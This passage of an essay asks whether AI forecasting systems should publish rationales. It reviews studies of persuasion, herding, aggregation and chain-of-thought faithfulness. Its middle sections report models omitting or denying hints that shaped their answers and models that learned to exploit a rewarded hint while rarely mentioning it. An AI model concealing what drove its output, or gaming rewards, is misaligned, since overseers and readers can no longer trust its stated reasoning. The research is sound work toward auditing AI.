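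The evidence on closeness is fairly weak. Guo and colleagues report no significance test for it, and a few extreme estimates make their averages less tidy than these distances. The explanations were also tables of dollar amounts, which people may read differently from an argument. Still, the result suggests that a rationale would be more useful if it marked the facts readers probably don't know. For the question about military leaders in the Bright Line Watch survey, that would mean starting with Nancy Lacore's candidacy, which the Metaculus crowd had missed, and leaving the general background until later.

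Business forecasting software has used prose explanations for longer. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) gave 116 business students the same 30 share-price forecasts, each with a single best estimate and a 95% range. The explanations were either one line or four to five lines long, and used either confident words such as "definitely" or cautious ones such as "probably". The students could change any forecast they disliked.

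Neither the length nor the confidence of an explanation affected how often or how much students changed the single estimates. But students who read explanations that were both long and confident changed the width of the ranges less, by 14% on average, compared with 16–17% in the other three groups. This effect is small, and much weaker than the tournament raters' preference for long rationales. Every group got some explanation, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. Gönül and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that compared forecasts with and without explanations, and found that explanations made people more willing to accept a forecast.

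The students' opinions of the explanations were more closely related to whether they changed an estimate. In a class that also rated the explanations, students changed 27% of the estimates whose explanation they found helpful and 55% of those whose explanation they found misleading. This may only mean that people call an explanation helpful when they already agree with its conclusion.

The share prices in this experiment were artificial, and a standard formula produced every forecast from past prices alone. The new government subsidy described in the sample explanation was therefore fictional, and the formula could not have considered it. The students still rated the explanations as somewhat helpful on average.

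### Reasons without a number

A rationale can also change people's minds when no forecast comes with it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and had people rate the plausibility of the correct answer and of one wrong answer, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some raters first read an argument for the answer by GPT-4o, some read an argument against it, and some read both. These are the average ratings across the two sets of questions the researchers used:

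| What raters read | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The questions needed only common sense, and the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, so a careful reader's judgment should have barely changed. Even when people read arguments for both sides, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers was a third smaller than when people read no arguments. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other raters, which could explain some of the difference, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

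People rated correct answers lower after reading arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing at length that something obvious is plausible makes listeners suspect it is only plausible. A forecasting company could have the same problem, since 1,500 words of support might make a 97% forecast seem less certain than the number alone would.

The arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the rating of correct answers by more than a full point. FutureSearch's rationale for the cold forecast gives four reasons why infections won't halve and none why they might. A reader who started at 20% could end up well below the forecast's 7% if they treat the four reasons as additional evidence, when the 7% already accounts for them.

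Readers in this experiment already knew the answers, so they could learn little from the arguments. With forecasting questions, they often have more to learn. Few readers of the cold forecast know how much the COVID lockdowns reduced rhinovirus infections, for example, and facts like that can improve their estimates. This experiment could not measure that benefit.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

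Publishing an AI's reasoning would do harm only if readers followed a bad forecast further when it came with reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Participants rated whether statements were true on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

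For news headlines, a wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. The reason increased the wrong verdict's effect by over 40% for both kinds of headline, but most of the total effect came from the verdict itself. A company therefore can't stop bad forecasts from misleading people just by withholding the rationale.

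Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were about as easy to mislead as the others, and those who said they knew a topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when the AI gave reasons for it. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the conclusion didn't follow from the explanation than when it did. For true headlines, the effect was not statistically significant. So readers do examine the argument to some extent, but they are more likely to miss a false premise in a valid argument than a conclusion that doesn't follow.

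This is a bad sign for AI rationales, because current models rarely make obvious logical errors. A typical mistake is more like Preseen's 98% forecast on the law against lawsuits, which Bright Line Watch caught by checking the evidence. Participants in an online experiment have little reason to check the evidence. The researchers also deliberately made the AI deceptive and selected coherent explanations, so an honest system's mistakes may be somewhat easier to spot.

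### A good assistant and a bad one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the best-known experiment on actual forecasting. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, the number of commercial flights and the dollar's value in roubles. They could chat with an AI assistant as they worked. One group's assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model told not to make forecasts.

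Errors were 24% lower than the control group's among people who used the good forecasting assistant and 28% lower among those who used the bad one. The difference between the two was within the noise, so at face value the bad assistant helped as much as the good one.

This result is largely due to one question about Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power on the network), which many people seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The bad assistant's users gave a median answer five orders of magnitude higher than the others, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, and the difference between them became statistically significant. The researchers decided to remove the question after seeing the data, but their reason is convincing.

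It is still unclear why the bad assistant helped at all. When the researchers asked each assistant for a forecast directly, the bad one was too high by 46% on flights and by 471% on migrants, while the good one was off by 4% and 20%. On flights, the bad assistant's users were much more accurate than the control group. Few people know roughly how many flights operate in a day, so even a figure that is 46% too high may be better than their own guess. On migrants, the bad assistant's users did about as well as the control group, so they can't have simply copied its forecast.

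People therefore seem to have discounted the worst advice, though it isn't clear how. They might have noticed weak reasoning, looked up the facts, or had a conversation in which the assistant gave a better number. Nobody recorded their estimates before the chat, so we can't calculate the weight of advice. The number and the reasons also arrived together, so we can't separate their effects. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also notes that the experiment doesn't identify what caused the improvement.

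Today's systems are far more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo was without web access, so readers need different skills to judge their forecasts. Common sense is enough to reject the worst answers from an assistant that is often wildly wrong. But if an assistant is about as good as a superforecaster, its errors are smaller and harder to see, and a typical reader who overrides its forecast will usually end up with a worse one.

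### A direct test

The obvious experiment would show forecasters an AI's probability with and without its rationale. We found no published example, although two recent designs come close. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people play a city manager who makes a forecast, receives advice and then makes a final forecast. The game varies whether the advice is labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people see an AI's verdict with no explanation, with an explanation of the verdict, or with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The AI is sometimes wrong, and people choose between using its answer and doing more research. A forecasting experiment should offer the same choice, because it is a good measure of scrutiny.

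A direct test could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose questions that will resolve within a few months and collect forecasts from a strong system and a weak one, each with its own rationale.
2. Participants give their own probability for each question.
3. They then see, at random, the number, the rationale with all probabilities removed, both, or neither. Nobody tells them which system it came from.
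4. They can look things up, and then give a final probability.
5. Once the questions resolve, the researchers calculate Brier scores and compare the weight people gave to each system.

Suppose people who see only the predictions give a strong system and a weak one the same weight, 0.4. If adding rationales changes the weights to 0.6 for the strong system and 0.2 for the weak one, the rationales help people tell the systems apart. If both weights rise to 0.6, the rationales only make people more deferential. Researchers who tested just the strong system would find a higher weight and better Brier scores in either case, and might wrongly credit the readers' judgment for the improvement.

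The experiment would need about 1,700 participants, instead of 400, to reliably detect an effect of the size that Choi and colleagues observed, if its precision per person matched theirs. Asking each person about many questions would reduce that number.

### When everyone reads the same forecast

Advice can make every reader more accurate on average and still make the group less accurate. Suppose three people estimate how many cars a company will deliver. The true number will be 110,000, but an AI forecasts 130,000, and each person gives that forecast a weight of 0.75.

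| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's forecast | 80 | 100 | 150 | 110 |
| After | 117.5 | 122.5 | 135 | 125 |

The typical person's error falls from about 27 to 15. But the average of the three was exactly right before and is now 15 too high. Two people had guessed too low and one too high, so their errors cancelled. After following the same advice, they are all too high. This is herding, and a standard identity, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to AI forecasters, shows why it happens:

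crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the individual forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance of individual forecasts from the crowd's mean. Shared advice reduces both individual error and spread, so the crowd's forecast gets worse whenever spread falls by more than individual error.

Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect by scoring each group's median forecast. When they excluded the hash-rate question, the bad assistant reduced the typical individual's error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the error of the group's median from 0.15 to 0.28. The good assistant lowered both errors. But with all six questions included, the bad assistant's group had the most accurate median, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

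Reading several AI systems offers less protection than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without web access. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces squared error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

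*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1.3.

Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will miss by the same amount if it happens, even if neither copied the other or made a mistake. However, the models do share a bias, as all three overestimated the chance of "yes".

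Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, found a similar problem with newer models on 113 tournament questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that removing either from the best five-forecast team lowered the team's score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it lowered the score by about 1.7 points. The sample is small and the differences have no error bars, but a reader who wants a second opinion should probably look for a system that often disagrees with the first.

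There is little evidence so far that AI has reduced the independence of expert crowds. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and found no detectable shift towards the models' answers. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covers a period when the models were much worse than the crowd, which gave experts a good reason to ignore them that has since mostly disappeared.

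Good Judgment worries that AI systems copy market prices, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same concern. If traders treat a copied forecast as independent support for the price, they become more confident even though no one has learned anything. Traders may also follow a prominent forecast they doubt because they expect others to follow it. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin included this motive in a well-known model of public information.

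Publishing the reasoning could reduce herding or increase it. It can reveal that two forecasts rest on the same evidence, but if thousands of people read the same reasons, they will tend to focus on those and overlook others. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, groups of AI agents avoid herding and revise their forecasts more thoughtfully when each agent gets different evidence. People may not behave the same way, but the principle applies to any crowd.

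A forecasting platform can preserve much of the crowd's independence by asking readers for their own probability before showing them the AI's forecast and rationale. It can then publish the average of those first answers next to the average of the final ones. If the AI is wrong, readers can compare the two averages to see whether the crowd would have done better without it.

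## Whether the published reasoning is what produced the number

Suppose a forecasting system runs five times on one question and gets 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 40%. The developer takes the median, 8%, and recalibrates it by multiplying the log odds by 1.5:

log(0.08/0.92) ≈ −2.44

−2.44 × 1.5 ≈ −3.66

A log odds of −3.66 is a probability of about 2.5%, so the company publishes 2.5%. This is lower than all five runs' forecasts. Each run came with its own reasoning, and none of that reasoning leads to 2.5%.

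The published forecast may still be good. If events that the system put at 8% in the past happened about 2.5% of the time, the correction is right. But the reason for the correction is then the system's record on other questions, which doesn't appear in any of the five texts. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the forecast, and even five honest texts would leave out a large part of what produced this one.

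### How real systems combine their runs

Real systems work much like this example. According to Metaculus's account of its mid-2025 tournament, its in-house bots do one internet search, run the same prompt five times and submit an aggregate of the five forecasts. The winning bot also made five final predictions, but split them between three language models. The best open-source bot of spring 2026 takes the median of several models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, prize winners in autumn 2025 used an average of about 28 model calls per question, and 38% of them set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts. A 3% minimum would turn the 2.5% above into 3%, which would match the first run only by coincidence.

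How the runs are combined can matter as much as anything in their reasoning. If the developer had used the mean (13.6%) instead of the median, the same correction would have given 5.9% rather than 2.5%. The median also ignores how far an outlier is from the other runs, so if the fifth run had found decisive evidence and answered 99% instead of 40%, the company would still have published 2.5%.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that combined six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version of GPT-4 with extra training, using a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers. The extra training had already weakened the link between the model's reasoning and its forecast. The researchers generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning about questions with known answers and kept the 13,253 whose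 forecasts beat the human crowd's and were within 15 percentage points of it. They then averaged each forecast with the crowd's before using it for training. If a piece of reasoning ended at 20% and the crowd was at 30%, the model learned to follow that reasoning with 25%. This was a sensible precaution against overconfidence, but it trained the model to give different numbers from the ones its reasoning supported.

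Some corrections depend on forecasts for other questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a system that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. These can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%. The paper proposes to reconcile such forecasts by reasoning over the evidence for all the related questions at once. That should make the forecasts more sensible, but a reader might then have to look in another question's rationale to find out why a forecast changed.

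A company that publishes 2.5% could print the reasoning from the 8% run beside it, but readers would then see an argument for a probability about three times as high as the forecast. It could instead ask a model to write a new rationale for 2.5%, but the model would have to sound more certain than any of the runs were. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies AI systems that judge other texts, uses "rationalization bias" to mean systematically producing persuasive explanations that cite things that didn't cause the decision. A rationale written to fit a corrected number could easily be an example.

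The best solution is to publish the runs' reasoning with one extra line, such as "Five runs gave 3% to 40%; we took the median, 8%, and corrected it to 2.5% based on past results." That line is easy to add and describes the last steps accurately. It matters most for very low and very high forecasts because, as Alur and colleagues note, the correction hardly changes a forecast near 50%. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 lowers 8% to 2.5%, but lowers 45% only to 43%.

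### Planting a hint

The extra line doesn't help if the individual runs are unfaithful. To test this, researchers plant something in the prompt that they know will influence the model, and see whether the model admits it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
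2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint pointing to it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Ask the question again with the hint, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model read the reasoning and judge whether it mentions the hint. If it does, count the reasoning as faithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) covers most of the history of testing whether models' explanations reflect what produced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. They found that these biases changed models' answers but were left out of the explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out a long trace before they answer. Claude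 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were longer on average than the faithful ones, which is a problem because human raters like long rationales. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model demonstrably used a hint but denied seeing one.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. So the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to AI in general, and a company that wants faithful rationales can choose among models that differ widely. But the exact figures depend on how the responses are classified. In earlier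 work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young's most important result for publishers is that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers written for users. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most things, and that a keyword search also counts traces that mention the hint only to dismiss it. Either way, a rationale written for readers is more like the answer than the trace, so a company that publishes its rationales and keeps its traces private is probably publishing the less faithful of the two.

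Young also describes an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The current market price is usually a very helpful hint in a forecasting prompt. If forecasting systems behave the same way, they will tend to leave out the price's influence, which is what readers most need to know about when they combine a forecast with the market's.

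### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves too many small influences for any readable text to list. Reasoning that omits the professor might still accurately describe everything else that mattered.

The researchers checked this with three small models. The hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots and asked the models for the answer again. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the text often had some influence on the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

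Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each model's reasoning many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpret the rise as a sign that the models had left out the hint for brevity. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also reach 89% over 16 independent tries (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a reader of a published forecast sees only one rationale. When the hint came through formatting or metadata instead of from a professor, extra samples made little difference.

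The objection is right about what "unfaithful" should mean, and it is a good reason not to accuse a model of lying. But it is much less reassuring to people who have to use the forecast, because a rationale that omits that the number came mainly from a market price misleads them whether the omission was deceptive or just for brevity.

Some developers try to fix the problem in training. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a new training reward improves both accuracy and faithfulness. Its hint test is also stricter than the usual one, because the hints point to wrong answers on questions the model otherwise gets right. The questions are open-ended, so the model is less likely to land on the hinted answer by luck. Zaman and Srivastava warn against simply rewarding models for mentioning hints, because a model could learn to mention every hint in the prompt, including those that had no effect on it.

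### Removing a source from a forecast

Real requests for forecasts rarely include a fake professor, so a more relevant test is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether the probability and the reasoning change together. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. Each of 354 questions came with a set of news articles. The researchers removed one article at a time, ran the model three times, and compared the average probability and the wording of the reasoning with those from runs on the full set.

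Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. The article seemed to matter in those 460 cases, but in 107 of them (23%) a reader could not have told this from the text, because the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs on the same prompt.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 23%. Some of the forecasts probably moved by chance, in which case there was no effect to report. On the other hand, the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and strings of characters, and these scores also vary by chance. Even if removing an article had no effect on the text, the score would be above the normal level about half the time, and the case would count as a change.

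When the researchers added a fake article instead of removing a real one, the model's rationales reflected what influenced its forecasts more faithfully. On 81.2% of 489 questions, the model relied on the fake article and cited it. On 14.7% it mentioned the article but did not rely on it, and on only 2.5% it changed its forecast without mentioning the article. Relying on the fake article was poor judgment, but the rationales disclosed it. That would have been very useful to readers, who could have checked the citation and found that the source was fake.

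Another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the reasoning comes after the decision. The researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter model answer without reasoning. Its answer matched its usual one on 67% of the main test questions, with nearly the same confidence. Letting it reason first raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The stated reasons could still be true, since the model had the articles in its prompt and could have weighed them before writing anything. But readers shouldn't assume that the text records the model reaching its answer step by step.

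This result may not apply to the leading forecasting systems, which use much larger models and choose their own searches. If a system looks up Intercept's roadmap because of something it has just written, that text has affected the forecast. Nobody has published a comparable test of FutureSearch, Preseen or Mantic.

Such a test is possible. For the cold forecast, researchers would:

1. List the facts in the rationale, such as the small fall in rhinovirus infections during the COVID lockdowns, and a similar number of facts that the system retrieved but did not cite.
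2. Rerun the whole system many times with one fact changed in its sources, for example with the small fall replaced by a 90% fall.
3. Compare the final published probabilities, after aggregation and recalibration, with those from unchanged runs.
4. Check whether the cited facts move the forecast more than the uncited ones, and in the direction that the rationale implies.

Changing a fact works better than deleting it, because the model may fill in a deleted figure from its training data. The researchers would also need to control the search results so that the system couldn't retrieve the true figure. Even then, changing an important fact can leave the forecast the same if another fact supports the same conclusion, so they should sometimes change several together.

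The main obstacle is noise. If single runs varied as much as the five at the start of this section, reliably detecting a shift of five percentage points would take about 140 runs with the original fact and 140 with the changed one. At $8 a run, testing one sentence would cost over $2,200. If runs typically differed from their average by four points, ten of each would be enough. A company could afford to test a sample of its forecasts this way, but few readers could afford to test the forecast they care about.

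An auditor with access to the model can use a method that takes fewer resources. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether an answer would be correct. When they changed the evidence, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the two still moved together 78.5% of the time. An auditor can use the probe to detect that something has influenced the forecast, but not to identify what it was.

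### What happened when the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

All these experiments take the reasoning as given and test whether it is faithful. But people often reason differently when they expect an audience, and AI developers may train their systems with an audience in mind. The best evidence of this in people comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve.

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and they had kept typed transcripts. Most members believed that only the minutes survived until they learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for everything they said from then on. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned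 Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after, using the 19 members who served in both periods. They looked separately at the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, and the discussion of interest rates, where members mostly react to the chairman's proposal. The table shows the average change per member. An asterisk marks changes statistically significant at the 5% level.

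| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9%* |
| Separate statements | −10% | −15.7%* |
| Questions asked | −2.5% | −29.4%* |
| Numbers quoted | +53.2%* | +44.6%* |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures, and they questioned each other less in the interest-rate discussion. Some of this may instead be because the economy changed over those years, or because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

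To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Newer members have more reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. In the discussion of the economy, they used more data and covered more topics than before, relative to their colleagues. In the discussion of interest rates, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. Publicity seems to have made them better prepared and more conformist.

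Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had already found the conformity in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), which tested whether the release of transcripts had changed committee members' incentives to disagree. In their data, which covered 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change. They add in a VoxEU summary that prepared statements had replaced many off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions, possibly at the expense of real deliberation.

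The overall effect on the quality of the committee's reasoning is less clear. Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how much the topics that member raised carried over into what colleagues, especially Greenspan, later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is reasonable, but colleagues can take up a topic without making a better decision.

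Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, fitted a mathematical model to the committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity made correct recommendations more likely in recessions, less likely in booms, and more likely overall, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent. These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe what the right interest rate was. Still, two different methods suggest that publishing the transcripts did more good than harm, even though it reduced open disagreement.

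### Training a model on its readers' reactions

A language model has no career to protect. If a company starts publishing an existing system's rationales, the system will produce the same forecasts as before, unless someone mentions the readers in its prompt. In this respect, publication is safer with AI than with a committee, whose members changed their behaviour as soon as they knew about it.

The Fed's experience is relevant if a developer trains the model on people's reactions to its rationales, for example by rewarding text that customers rate highly. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this with a forecasting model, so what follows is an inference from the Fed's experience and the hint tests.

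The benefit at the Fed came from extra preparation. A model under similar pressure might learn to do more research, which would probably improve its forecasts. It might also learn to put more numbers in its text without doing more research, because that takes less work and raters like facts. A developer can get the extra research more directly by paying for more searches and rewarding accuracy.

Conformity could harm an AI system more than it harmed the committee. Suppose customers dislike rationales that reach strange conclusions, and after training the five runs give 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 10% instead of ranging from 3% to 40%. The median is still 8%, but the developer can no longer see that one line of argument led to 40%. Averaging also helps less when the runs are similar.

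Publishing deliberations can also push the real reasoning off the record. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor's recollection that the chairman used to visit each governor privately before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. They couldn't rule out that such conversations affected their results, though the results were stronger among the regional presidents, who worked outside Washington. The equivalent for a model is an influence on its answer that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers found something close to this when they trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

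A developer can reduce these risks by rewarding the forecast only for accuracy and never training the reasoning trace on readers' reactions. A separate model can then turn the trace into a readable rationale. That model didn't make the forecast, however, and if the developer trains it to please readers, it will learn to leave out the awkward parts. An auditor could still check the rationale against the trace, which would remain reliable enough for that purpose. If readers' ratings also shape the trace, the auditor has nothing reliable to check the rationale against.

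### Checking the argument anyway

Supporters of publication reasonably reply that readers can check an argument wherever it came from, as Bright Line Watch did with Nancy Lacore's candidacy.

The reply works when a single fact settles the question, as it did there, or when readers want material for their own forecasts. It works much less well for someone deciding whether to believe the 7% forecast for colds.

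Suppose a virologist shows that rhinovirus infections fell by 90% during the lockdowns, not modestly, as FutureSearch wrote in its rationale. If the 7% depended on that claim, readers should raise it. If the system got 7% from a general sense that ambitious health projects fail, and added the lockdowns afterwards, the correction shows only that one sentence is wrong. Without knowing which happened, the virologist can't say how far the forecast should move. The same problem arises when every claim is true, because claims that didn't produce the number are no evidence that the system reached it sensibly.

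A reader also can't discover what the rationale leaves out by checking the argument. The reader can verify four reasons why the number of colds won't halve and never learn that the system relied mostly on a rival's published forecast.

The company can avoid part of the problem by calculating its forecast from a published model, such as one that multiplies the probabilities of the four requirements, because the calculation then produces the number. Young describes a similar approach, in which a language model translates a question into computer code and the code works out the answer, but notes that this approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. For a forecast about colds, the system would still have to choose the four probabilities by judgment, and its stated reasons for them could be as unfaithful as any others.

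A calculated forecast may also be less accurate than an average of many runs. A company that wants to keep the extra accuracy can publish both figures. If the calculation gives 12% and the average is 7%, readers will know that something outside the published argument accounts for the difference.

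## Whether disclosed methods get gamed: the record of credit ratings

A faithful rationale helps readers more than an unfaithful one, but it also helps anyone who wants to change the forecast without changing the facts. FutureSearch's rationale for the cold forecast cites Intercept's own roadmap, which puts a product at least five to seven years away. If the roadmap influenced the 7% forecast, Intercept could probably raise the next one by shortening the timeline on its website to three years.

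Credit rating agencies have long disclosed much about how they reach their ratings, and before 2008 the banks they rated had billions of dollars at stake. The agencies' record is the best available evidence on how people use a forecaster's method once they know it.

### A rating is a forecast of default

A credit rating grades a debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. AAA is the best grade, and anything below BBB is "junk". The tables that the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) used in 2005 put the chance of default within seven years at about 0.14% for an AAA corporate bond, 4.6% for a BBB bond and 32.2% for a B bond (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009, *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*).

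The ratings that failed most badly in the financial crisis were for pooled debt. In these deals, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a bank or fund buys many loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the income from the pool. Investors in the bottom slice take the first losses, and those in the top slice lose money only after the slices below are worth nothing. One CDO that Benmelech and Dlugosz describe held $300 million of mostly junk-grade corporate loans, but S&P rated 79% of the deal AAA because the other 21% would absorb losses first.

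S&P decided whether a top slice could be AAA in roughly three steps:

1. Its software, CDO Evaluator, gave each loan a chance of default, made an assumption about how far defaults happen together, and simulated the pool many times.
2. The software then found a level of defaults that the pool was no more likely to exceed than an AAA bond is to default. In the typical deal this was 41% of the pool.
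3. The bank ran simulations of its own to check that investors in the top slice would still get all their money if that many loans defaulted.

A committee of analysts made the final rating decision. S&P gave its CDO Evaluator software free to the banks that assembled the deals, so a bank could try out many versions of a deal before S&P reviewed any of them. Its outputs included "excess collateral", the percentage of the pool that the bank could remove, or had to add, for the deal to have "just enough" support for a given rating.

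### How to pass a known test

An invented example shows what a bank can do with this knowledge. Suppose an agency gives its top rating to the senior slice of any pool of 1,000 mortgages with a predicted default rate of 6% or less. Its model looks only at the borrower's credit score, and predicts that 4% of high-score loans and 12% of low-score loans will default. It ignores whether the lender checked the borrower's income, which also matters:

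| Borrower's score | Default rate if the lender checked income | Default rate if it didn't | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Low | 8% | 16% | 12% |

The model's predictions are correct for past pools, where lenders had checked half the incomes in each group. The bank now adjusts a new pool until it passes.

| Pool | Predicted defaults | True expected defaults | Top rating? |
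|---|---|---|---|
| 300 low-score loans, half of incomes checked | 6.4% | 6.4% | No |
| 250 low-score loans, half of incomes checked | 6.0% | 6.0% | Yes |
| 250 low-score loans, no incomes checked | 6.0% | 8.5% | Yes |

The first change makes the pool safer, so disclosing the threshold did some good. The second raises the number of defaults by over 40% without affecting the rating. Loans without an income check are riskier and therefore cheaper, and the bank keeps the difference. The bank had to know what the model leaves out to make the second change. The agency might not notice until the loans start to default, because its model still fits all its past data.

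### What banks did before 2008

In April 2010 the *New York Times* reported that banks had done much the same with real deals. According to Miller's summary, *Banks Gamed Rating Agencies Using Their Models* (2010), the agencies had published their models to be transparent, and the banks worked backwards from them to design pools that would pass. Former Goldman Sachs employees called this "ratings arbitrage", meaning putting the worst possible bonds into a deal for a given rating, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Were the Ratings Agencies Duped Rather Than Dumb* (2010). The Daily Beast describes how banks also added a small amount of commercial property to a pool of mortgages so that the formula would count it as more diverse. Banks also hired people who had worked at the agencies, so keeping the formulas secret would have only partly protected them.

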